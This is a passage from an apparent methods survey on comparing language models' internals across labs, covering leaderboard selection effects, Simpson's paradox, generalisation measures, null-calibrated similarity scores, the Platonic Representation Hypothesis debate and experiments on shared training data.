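Selection can strongly affect benchmark scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. Submitting several versions can help even if they are identical, because their scores vary by chance. Anyone who relates internal statistics to these scores may therefore attribute a high score to a model's internals when it was partly due to chance.

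### Trends that reverse

Differences between families can be large enough to reverse a trend. In *Simpson's paradox*, a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Here is an invented example with two labs:

| Lab | Model | Internal statistic | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 1 | 70 |
| A | medium | 2 | 72 |
| A | large | 3 | 74 |
| B | small | 5 | 50 |
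| B | medium | 6 | 52 |
| B | large | 7 | 54 |

Within each lab, the score rises by 2 points for every unit of the statistic, but across all six models it falls by 4 points per unit, with a correlation of −0.85. Lab B's models have higher values of the statistic and lower scores, perhaps because Lab B has worse data.

A regression that gives each lab its own intercept recovers the slope of +2. These intercepts, known as *fixed effects*, absorb everything that is constant within a lab, even if nobody recorded it. The random intercepts described earlier don't protect against confounding in the same way, because they assume that differences between labs are unrelated to the statistic. But fixed effects can't estimate the effect of anything that never varies within a lab, such as a tokenizer shared by all its models. They also don't remove confounding from variables that do vary within labs.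 In the table, model size rises with both the statistic and the score, so size may explain the slope.

Such a reversal has occurred with statistics computed from the weights of real networks. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analysed hundreds of public models, mostly for images and language, without access to their training or test data. For each weight matrix W with N rows, they computed the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as

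λ^(−α).

The exponent α describes the shape of this distribution, and a smaller α means a larger proportion of large eigenvalues. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue describes its scale. Martin and colleagues multiplied the two for each layer and averaged the products across layers to get one number per model, called weighted alpha.

Within each of four series of image classifiers, weighted alpha and published accuracy ranked the models almost identically, with Kendall rank correlations between 0.89 and 1 in absolute value. (A value of 1 means the rankings match perfectly or are exact opposites.) But three of the series contained only four to six models, and models in such a series differ mainly in depth, the number of layers. Deeper models are usually more accurate, so a statistic that only tracked depth would rank them about as well.

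A contest gave researchers a way to look at depth separately. Its organisers had released about 150 image classifiers in groups of equal depth. Within a group, the models differed in training settings such as weight decay, *batch size* (the number of examples per update) and *dropout* (the share of units switched off at random during training). Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a reversal among 54 models that recognise house numbers in photographs:

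| Statistic | Better models should have | Better models at equal depth have | Better models across all depths have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (log of largest eigenvalue) | lower values | higher values | lower values |
| Shape (α) | lower values | lower values | higher values |

Traditional learning theory favours small weights, and its prediction matches the data only when the models are pooled, while the prediction from the theory behind α holds only when models of equal depth are compared. One group may be an exception, and some of the trends within groups are weak. The contest's other 96 models showed no reversal.

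Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale captures large changes in architecture, while shape captures finer changes in training settings. Weighted alpha combines the two, and its correlation with accuracy does not reverse, which could explain why it worked on public models. This explanation is plausible, but they developed it from the same data in which they noticed the reversal. Comparing models of equal depth also doesn't remove every confounder. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights and can affect accuracy in other ways.

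Whether to split the data by a variable depends on what causes what. Developers choose a model's depth before training, so depth can influence both the weights and the accuracy, and it makes sense to compare models of the same depth. Splitting models by something their internals influence, such as whether they passed a safety test, could create a false correlation in the same way as looking only at released models.

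### A test with seven hyperparameters

Researchers who train their own models can avoid bundled changes. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 image classifiers, one for every combination of seven *hyperparameters* (settings that the developer chooses) with three values each. The hyperparameters were batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. So a high learning rate, for example, was no more common in deep networks than in shallow ones.

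Jiang and colleagues wanted to know which of about 40 measures, many of them computed from the weights, explain the *generalisation gap*, which is how much more often a network errs on new images than on its training images. A measure can predict the gap without causing it. For example, a measure that revealed a network's depth but was otherwise random would have a Kendall correlation of 0.36 with the gap. They therefore designed a test based on conditional independence.

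1. Take two networks. Let V_μ be +1 if the first has the higher value of the measure and −1 if it has the lower one. Let V_g record in the same way which network has the larger gap.
2. Choose a set S of hyperparameters to hold fixed, and let *u* stand for their values. Compute the *conditional mutual information*, which is how much V_μ reveals about V_g once these values are known:

I(V_μ; V_g | S) = Σ p(u) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | u) log [ p(V_μ, V_g | u) / ( p(V_μ | u) p(V_g | u) ) ].

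The first sum runs over the values *u* and the second over the four combinations of signs. Dividing this quantity by the conditional entropy H(V_g | S), the uncertainty about V_g before anyone looks at the measure, gives a result between 0 and 1. The calculation is repeated for every S with at most two hyperparameters, and the lowest result is kept.

Suppose a measure picks the network with the larger gap in 90% of pairs, and both signs are equally common. With nothing held fixed, its normalised score is 0.53. If its success comes entirely from depth, it is right in only half of the pairs of equal depth, so its score on those pairs is 0. The final score is the lowest of these scores, so it is also 0.

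One of the better measures was a version of *sharpness*, which reflects how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, is enough to make the network start making errors on its training images. It scored 0.054. For comparison, the true gap with moderate random noise added scored only 0.050. The number of parameters scored 0. A measure based on the largest stretch of each layer scored 0.036 even though it predicted in the wrong direction, with larger values going with smaller gaps, because the test detects both positive and negative associations.

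A high score shows that no one or two of the seven hyperparameters fully account for the association. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that three together still might. Holding all seven fixed would not help, because the networks being compared would then have the same settings and the conditional mutual information would be zero. A factor outside the grid could also influence both the measure and the gap. For example, Jiang and colleagues did not vary the training data within the grid, but data is one of the main differences between labs.

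A high score also doesn't show that changing the measure in a trained network would change its accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier. The size of its weights can help predict its accuracy on new data, but doubling all the weights doesn't change any of its predictions.

They mainly object to averaging because it can hide failures. They trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of settings, which included two image datasets and four training set sizes. They then compared networks that differed in a single setting and counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap. They judged each measure by its worst comparison rather than its average over all comparisons. Every measure was wrong every time in at least one comparison, even after they had removed comparisons too noisy to judge. The measures were more reliable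 for some changes than for others, and most correctly predicted the effect of more training data.

People who compare public language models could also report the trend in each family and pay attention to the worst case. If an internal statistic predicts sycophancy in four families but not in a fifth, an average would hide the failure. The fifth family will usually differ from the others in many ways, so finding out why the prediction failed takes experiments that change one factor at a time.

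### Explaining differences between labs

When two labs' models differ, it is hard to single out a cause because so many ingredients differ too.

In 2026 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that some Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, did so before its own text could give the concept away, and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

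An independent researcher then tried to reproduce the result on the instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, and got no successes in 400 trials. The trials covered two concepts, love and text in capital letters, at five injection strengths. Weak injections left the text coherent, but the concept didn't appear in it. With strong injections, the model named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training combined with the scale of its largest models.

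The result is reasonable evidence that not every large model with post-training has this ability. Each concept had 40 trials at each strength, and zero successes in 40 is unlikely if the true rate is above about 7%. But Lindsey tested many more concepts, and these two may be unusually hard for Llama. The strict criterion may also have contributed to the result, since Lederman and Mahowald found that large open models can detect that something is unusual without identifying the concept.

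The comparison can't show why the models differ. Claude and Llama have different pretraining data and post-training, and may also differ in size and architecture, which Anthropic doesn't disclose for Claude. The replication also used weights rounded to 8 bits and different software for injecting the vectors. Lindsey's comparisons within the Claude family are better evidence that post-training matters. Claude base models scored at or below zero, and versions trained only to be helpful did worse than the standard ones. But these results don't show that Llama fails because of Meta's post-training. Testing that would require giving the same Llama base model several kinds of post-training.

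The effect of even a single ingredient can be hard to separate from the effect of the model family. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gave language models two copies of the same token and recorded the next token they predicted as most likely. Repeating this for thousands of tokens gives a map for each model, and these maps can be compared. They describe outputs, but attributing their differences to a cause raises the same problem as with internal statistics.

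The first sample had twelve models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of texts. Eleven of them used the vocabulary of either GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX, so family and tokenizer were, in Vera Zúñiga's words, "the same variable". Vera Zúñiga then added seven models, for a total of seven tokenizer groups. Sharing a family raised the agreement between two maps by 0.20 on average, and sharing a tokenizer by 0.12. Vera Zúñiga infers that the resemblance within families is not mainly due to the tokenizer.

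The larger sample supports this less firmly than it might seem, because none of the added families has two members and every same-family pair still comes from the original twelve models. Members of a family also usually share a tokenizer, so the 0.20 probably includes some of the tokenizer's effect. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that family and tokenizer remain partly confounded.

Comparisons among the Pile models are more informative because they hold the corpus nearly fixed. The map of Pythia 410M agreed with that of another Pythia model, trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, for 64% of tokens, compared with 34% to 39% for models from three other families. A shared corpus alone therefore does not produce the agreement seen within the Pythia family. The remaining difference could come from architecture, model size or training settings. Numerical precision also matters, since running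 Pythia 410M at two precisions gave only 71% agreement.

Architecture may explain some of the pattern. Models with a *recurrent* design, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, had maps that resembled one another. But the sample contains only four such models, from the Mamba and RWKV families, and Vera Zúñiga formed the hypothesis after seeing two of the Mamba models mistaken for RWKV. A hybrid of the recurrent design and the usual one would have been a better test, but the hybrid chosen failed to load.

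## Similarity produced by the measure or the architecture

The explanations considered so far for a high similarity score all involve training: shared text, shared weights, distillation, or some property of language that any model would learn. But a score can also be high because of how researchers calculate it, or because networks of similar design respond to text similarly even before training. Much of the recent debate over whether capable models are converging concerns these other sources of similarity.

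### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns only from images and another only from text. An image and its caption are two views of the same scene, so a network that learns enough from either kind of data should end up with a similar representation of the scene.

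Their main measure is *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. A vision model processes 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and a language model reads the captions. For each image, researchers find the k other images that the vision model represents most similarly (k = 10) and the k other captions that the language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. If 3 of the 10 neighbours are the same in both lists, the item scores 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all items. Random neighbours among n items would give an average score of k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 here.

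On this measure, language models that predict text better overlap more with vision models, but the overlap is modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, about fourteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend when they used CKA, even between models of the same type.

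"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests several reasons why the representations in different networks might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a general-purpose network has less choice. A larger network is more likely to find the best of those representations, and training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. The paper also notes that convergence has limits, since an image can contain information that its caption leaves out.

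If the hypothesis is right, any sufficiently good model would arrive at a similar emotion geometry, so shared documents or weights would not be needed to explain why Jeong found it in several model families.

### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear to converge even when they have nothing in common. Larger models usually have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise a similarity score.

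The effect of width is easiest to see with random numbers. If two models produce independent random activations of width d for n inputs, their CKA averages about

d / (d + n).

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.50 at a width of 1,024 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. With only 21 inputs, it is above 0.99 at the larger width. Real activations vary along far fewer independent directions than their width allows, so the chance level is lower in practice, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. Jeong's measure, a rank correlation between two tables of cosine similarities, also avoids this problem because it averages about zero when the inputs are shuffled.

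Deeper models can get higher similarity scores because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Suppose scores between unrelated layers average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 144 independent scores would be about 0.43, and the highest of 1,024 about 0.46. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real difference would be smaller. Jeong avoided this problem too, by choosing each model's layer without looking at the other models.

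### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a version of the shuffle test called *null calibration*:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs. If the study reports the highest score over all layer pairs, use that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers. Its activations for one caption now sit beside the other model's activations for an unrelated image. The activations themselves don't change, so the widths and depths stay the same.
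3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the highest layer pair. Do this for 200 shuffles.
4. Sort the 201 scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
5. Replace the real score s with (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or with 0 if s is below the threshold.

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0. Identical representations still score 1.

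They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, as Huh and colleagues did. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability. Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of activations fits another after the best rotation.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
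| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remained, but the trends in overall geometry became much weaker. Even among near neighbours, the exact distances matched no better than chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the narrower *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which is that capable models increasingly match in which items are close together but not in how close they are.

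Calibration removes only the agreement that chance would produce. If two models agree because they learned from the same web pages, shuffling the inputs breaks that agreement, so the calibrated score counts it as genuine similarity. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if a test set contains several passages on each topic, researchers need shuffles that preserve those groups.

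Width may also increase agreement for a real reason, and not only as an artefact. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests that a model represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each attribute, such as being red or having wheels. These directions interfere with one another less in a wider network, so two wide networks would both reflect the objects' shared attributes more accurately. Across 30 models, the attribute directions were closer to right angles with one another in the wider ones. This doesn't invalidate null calibration, which estimates the chance level from the models' real activations.

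Their account also explains how models could agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Two objects that share many attributes will be close in any good model, but the distance depends on how heavily each model weights each attribute.

### Larger test sets

With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because the set contains no closer match. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, for which a vision model searching a large collection may pick another car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same model of car.

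The 1,024 original items remained the queries, but the collections searched for neighbours were much larger. With 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between images and text stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the items in the collection.

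Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. On this view, the "local" agreement that survived null calibration is also coarse, because 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%. They also found that recent language models that do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge overlap with DINOv2 less than the earlier trend predicted, although the trend partly continues when ability is measured by how well a model predicts text.

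The results within one type of data matter more for comparing labs' language models. Six language models read descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Within a category, the distances between items in one model correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the distances in models from other families. So language models agree with each other at a fine-grained level, while image and text models don't. But language models share far more of their training data and design with each other than with vision models, so both common training and convergence would predict this result.

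### What remains of local and global convergence

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that both sets of findings depend partly on details of the calculation.

Their first point is that the chance level of CKA varies between layers, because it depends on how many independent directions the activations use. When researchers calibrate the maximum score over all layer pairs against chance, the threshold ends up near the highest chance level of any pair, even if the best real score came from a different pair.

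Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its highest chance level is 0.20. Its calibrated score is 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. A larger model's best score is 0.45, and its highest chance level, from a different layer, is 0.35. Its calibrated score is 0.10 / 0.65, or 0.15. The larger model appears less similar, although its best score is higher.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. Within each family, they correlated the language model's size with its highest CKA against each of 17 vision models, then averaged the correlations.

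| Language model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA (first version) | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA still trended in the same direction in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

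Shi and colleagues' own evidence is also limited, because LLaMA and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so no trend within either family can have a p-value below 1/6. They also predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88.

Clipping extreme activation values, a routine processing step, had just as large an effect. Huh and colleagues clipped these values before scaling each vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends at BLOOMZ's middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the local trend, which remained after null calibration, can therefore depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

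The second reply concerns larger test sets. Ten neighbours are a smaller fraction of a larger set, so the comparison tests finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. For copies of Pythia 410M trained from different random seeds, the overlap hardly changed. Scores from sets of different sizes are comparable only if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set.

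Koepke and colleagues describe the role of the number of neighbours similarly. The remaining disagreement is largely about what should count as convergence. Vision and language models agree on broad neighbourhoods well beyond chance, which supports a modest form of local convergence, but they don't agree on fine distinctions. It is unresolved whether their overall geometry becomes more similar as the models get larger, because the answer changes with the layer, the clipping and the method of calibration.

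*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different argument for global agreement, based on comparing *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items in each model. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local result. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the Platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between two geometries they will ignore.

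### Untrained models and simple features

Shuffling shows how much similarity would arise by chance. Researchers can measure how much comes from the architecture by comparing untrained models, which have the same design as the trained ones but random weights.

Untrained models can resemble each other closely. Each gives every token a random starting vector, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If researchers average the vectors in each passage, two passages will look similar roughly to the extent that they share tokens. Two untrained models with the same tokenizer should therefore place many of the same passages close together. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured neighbour overlaps of 0.4 to 0.8 between untrained language models of the same family, and about 0.35 across families.

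Studies disagree about whether trained models are more alike than untrained ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared seven models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.46 with random weights and much higher with trained weights. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found the opposite, with a CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones.

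The studies used different models and texts, and the first corrected CKA for bias from small samples. Extreme activations may also contribute. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2 with Google's FLAN-T5 and found higher CKA at the middle layers for the untrained versions than for the trained ones. It attributes this to a few activation dimensions with very large values in trained models. CKA gives these dimensions most of the weight, so the score can be low if they respond to different inputs in the two models, even if the models agree in every other dimension. In a separate test of whether related items cluster together, the untrained versions showed no significant effect in any of 20 comparisons.

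*To Align or Not To Align* found an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and untrained language models, so training replaces much of the original geometry. A high score for untrained models proves that models can look similar without learning anything, but trained models may be similar for other reasons. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one is therefore not a reliable way to measure how much similarity was learned.

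Researchers can learn more by checking what the similarity predicts. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined the features that many vision models share. In trained models, the more widely shared features better predicted activity in macaque visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74), but untrained models showed no such relationship (0.06). However, the features shared by untrained models did help predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.67). Architecture and the images may therefore produce some of the structure that looks meaningful.

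That study also compared the models' features with simple statistics of the pixels. The equivalents for text are passage length, word frequency and shared words. In Jeong's comparison, for example, one could count the words in the passages for each emotion, build a table of distances from the counts, and see how well it matches the models' tables. A close match would suggest that the models' tables are similar largely because the models were given the same words. Hollowell's finding that Gemma's token embeddings already contain much of its emotion geometry makes this plausible.

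### Measurement choices that look like differences between labs

A poor choice of measurement can also make similar models look different, as may have happened with Gemma-3 1B. The base version's activations are nearly parallel (an anisotropy of 0.997), and Jeong found that its emotion geometry correlates at only 0.19 with the instruct version's, compared with at least 0.92 in the other families. This suggests that the measurement is unreliable for this model, so its low correlations with other labs' models are weak evidence of a real difference.

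Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from each model's table of similarities and dividing by another. This can't change the table's rank correlation or ordinary correlation with any other table. For example, subtracting 0.990 from similarities of 0.990, 0.992 and 0.996 and dividing by 0.006 gives 0, 0.33 and 1, which are in the same order and have the same relative spacing. A useful correction has to change the activations before anyone computes the similarities, for example by removing the few directions that dominate them.

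Besides noise, one or two huge dimensions may dominate Gemma's emotion directions. This would push cosine similarities towards 1 or −1, and the values in Gemma's table are more spread out than any other model's. Numerical precision may also contribute. At 16-bit precision, Gemma's activations stop being valid numbers from about the twelfth layer. Jeong used layer 9, where they are still valid, but suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision.

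Precision can easily be confounded with model size. In an earlier study, Jeong ran Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B at 8-bit precision because of limited memory, and the smaller models at 16-bit. Jeong later repeated the story-writing measurements on the two larger models at 16-bit, with the other settings unchanged. The distance tables from the two precisions correlated at only 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. When Jeong measured models from different labs in the same way, even the least similar pair among the five mature families scored 0.74.

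Some of this effect may come from differences between the stories. Rounding can change a word the model writes, and everything after it may then differ, so the two sets of activations probably come from different texts. Having both versions read the same passages would show how much rounding alone changes the activations.

The effects of such choices aren't additive. For Mistral, the tables correlated at 0.09 after a switch from reading to writing alone, and at 0.22 after a change in precision alone. When both changed, from reading at 16-bit precision to writing at 8-bit, the correlation was 0.41, higher than with either change alone. If two published studies find different geometries in two labs' models, a single correlation between their results can't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

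Jeong had to use different software to read activations from SmolLM2 and Mistral than from the other families. Running both programs on Llama 3.2 3B gave emotion directions with a cosine similarity of 0.999998, so the choice of software is unlikely to matter.

### Five models and several false leads

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) checked their early results in this way and abandoned several. They compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, Pythia 1.4B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo 1B and Mamba 1.4B. The first four are *transformers*, the usual design for language models, while Mamba is recurrent. They gave each model 200 short texts in ten categories, including facts, questions, code and emotional statements.

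The similarities between text categories had an average correlation of 0.914 across models, but much of this came from code and foreign-language text, which every model places far from ordinary English. Without those two categories, it was 0.808. When Gabriel and colleagues shuffled the category labels, the correlation still averaged 0.627, because even random groups of texts differ in things like word length and rarity, which all the models reflect. The correlation with the real labels was only just higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

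They then compared individual texts. Agreement was highest at the embedding layer, at 0.90 and 0.93 in two separate sets of texts. They discounted this result because texts with the same words have similar embeddings in any model.

Another result seemed to link the models' internals to their performance. Gabriel and colleagues combined the activations of all five models into a shared space and asked Pythia 48 questions. For 90% of the questions, the nearest question in that space had the same outcome, right or wrong, compared with 50% after shuffling. But Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of the 24 factual ones correctly, so a space that only separated arithmetic from factual questions would also score high. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83%, compared with 77% by chance. Pythia got only three of those questions wrong, so the test could easily have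 missed a weaker effect.

The agreement between individual texts at the final layer averaged 0.64 in the first set and 0.65 in the second, while shuffled pairings averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Text length and word rarity did not explain the agreement.

Architecture also seemed to matter. At the final layer, the four pairs that include Mamba had the fewest nearest neighbours in common. One of these pairs is Mamba and Pythia, which were both trained on the Pile, so a shared corpus did not make up for the difference in architecture. But averaging over all the tokens in a text may have put Mamba at a disadvantage, because its last token separated the categories better than the average did.

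Mamba also looked much less unusual on other measures. The gap between Mamba and the transformers almost disappeared three-quarters of the way through the network. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps that translate one model's activations into another's, and the most accurate of the 20 maps was between Mamba and SmolLM2.

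## Separating shared training data from a shared world

Training text can make models similar either because they learned from the same documents or because they learned from different documents about the same world. One model might learn about grief from obituaries and another from novels, and both could still represent grief as close to sadness because grieving people are usually sad.

### Why existing models cannot settle the question

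Let α be the proportion of training documents that two models have in common, and let s(α) be their similarity. Then

s(α) = s(0) + [s(α) − s(0)].

The first term is the similarity that would remain if the models shared no documents, and the bracket is what the shared documents add. Suppose, for illustration, that many pairs of models share half their documents (α = 0.5) and have a similarity s of 0.7. Shared documents might make no difference, so that s is 0.7 at every overlap. Or s might equal 0.5 + 0.4α, so that it would fall to 0.5 without them. Measuring a thousand more pairs with the same overlap would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not show which is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It is worse for models from different labs, because outsiders don't know α either.

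Even s(0) would include the effects of similar architectures and training settings as well as the influence of the world. Documents can also overlap without being identical, as when two newspapers rewrite the same agency report.

Shang and colleagues found that the step from one concept to another points in nearly the same direction in different language models. They write that fully independent training data is unattainable at today's scale, and that separating shared data from shared world structure remains an open question. They give three reasons to think that shared data is not the only cause of the similarity.

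Shang and colleagues' best argument comes from comparing language models with vision models, which learn from images. Llama 3 8B has a similarity of 0.306 with DINO, a vision model that learns without captions, and 0.311 with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Some similarity therefore seems possible without shared text. But two language models have an average similarity of 0.73 on the same captioned photographs, and the comparison with vision models can't explain why that figure is so much higher. The reason could be shared documents, or it could be that both models process language. The similarity between vision and language models rises to 0.49 for whole concepts, but Shang and colleagues represent each concept in a vision model by averaging images that people had sorted into a named category, so the measurement itself introduces human language.

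They also point to pairs of models with very different training data. CLIP and MAE, a vision model trained on a much smaller set of images, have a similarity of 0.376, and Llama 3 8B and Bloomz 560M have one of 0.611. Both are below the averages for their types, 0.45 and 0.73, as one would expect if shared data mattered. The lower figures don't prove that it does, because the models in each pair also differ greatly in size. Llama and Bloomz also share some training data, since both learned partly from Common Crawl. Better evidence comes from vision models with the same training objective, among which the choice of dataset made little difference.

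The third argument, that untrained networks show almost no similarity, doesn't help decide between the two explanations. Both predict this result, because an untrained network hasn't learned from any documents.

### Training pairs of models with a chosen overlap

Researchers who train the models can set α themselves. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) split collections of images and text into pairs of equal-sized training sets. Within each class of images, a proportion α of the examples appeared in both sets and the rest in only one. For text, they cut a corpus into 80 blocks and distributed the blocks across the two sets. They trained one model on each set and measured the CKA between the two models, with α ranging from 0 to 1.

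The models were image classifiers, a small image generator, and small language models trained on either Shakespeare or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Li and colleagues repeated each image experiment with ten random seeds and each text experiment with six. CKA rose with the overlap in almost every case, including on kinds of images and text that neither model had trained on. The image generator was a partial exception, perhaps because it was too small to learn much.

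They then varied the task while keeping the images identical. Each image combined a shape, a digit and a colour. At the lowest level of task overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three. CKA rose with task overlap, so the similarity of two networks trained on the same images can depend on their tasks. But the number of possible answers also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, so the tasks became more detailed as well as more similar.

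To compare these effects, Li and colleagues computed the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap, and 0.747 when both increased together. Mutual information measures how consistently CKA changes with overlap, not how much it changes. A rise in CKA from 0.90 to 0.91 with no random variation could give higher mutual information than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 with a lot of variation between seeds. The figures also come from different datasets and model types, so they don't show that task matters more than data.

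The combined experiment also had an exception. For two of the image collections, networks that shared more classes were less similar on images of those classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to features being more spread out when overlap is higher, but CKA doesn't depend on overall scale, so greater spread alone can't lower it.

These experiments establish that common data can make models more alike when everything else is equal. They can't show how much it contributes to the similarity of large language models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that the image classifiers went through their training images 70 to 100 times, which gives each image far more influence than a web page has when a large model trains on it once or a few times. Large models can memorise more from a single pass, though. All the pairs also had the same architecture, and even at zero overlap, both halves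 of the data came from one collection. For example, two models with no TinyStories in common still trained on stories that the same OpenAI models generated.

### Models trained in different languages

A stricter way to avoid shared documents is to train each model in a different language. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used Goldfish, a collection of small models each trained on text in one language. They chose nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. Each model has 125 million parameters, its own vocabulary and about 1,000 MB of training text, adjusted because some languages need more bytes to express the same content.

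Zhou and colleagues gave the models translations of the same sentences and averaged each model's activations over a sentence, with more weight on later tokens. Across the 36 pairs of languages, the CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled one model's sentences. For individual words matched between translations, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. The averages in the main text differ slightly from those in the appendix. With plain averaging over tokens, for example, the average is 0.72 in the main text, but the appendix values for the 36 pairs average 0.79. The shuffled values differ by about as much, so the gap between matched and shuffled sentences hardly changes.

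Similarity grew as the amount of training text increased from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models trained on at least 100 MB are also larger, but similarity also grew with training text among models of equal size. It was highest between languages with similar grammar, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German, compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Grammar may not be the reason, because languages with similar grammar are often spoken in neighbouring countries, where people write about the same events and translate each other's books.

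Zhou and colleagues argue that neither architecture nor surface features of the text can explain the gap between matched and shuffled sentences. The shuffle alone doesn't prove this. Long sentences usually have long translations, and names and numbers often carry over, so shuffling removes these surface matches too. Their next experiment, which fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's, is more convincing. They fitted the rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on roughly 1,000 new ones. The closest match to the rotated activations was the correct translation for 88.7% of the new sentences, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. Length and punctuation are very unlikely to identify the right sentence among a thousand that often.

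### Moving a fact from one model to another

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the second model can use what the rotation carries over.

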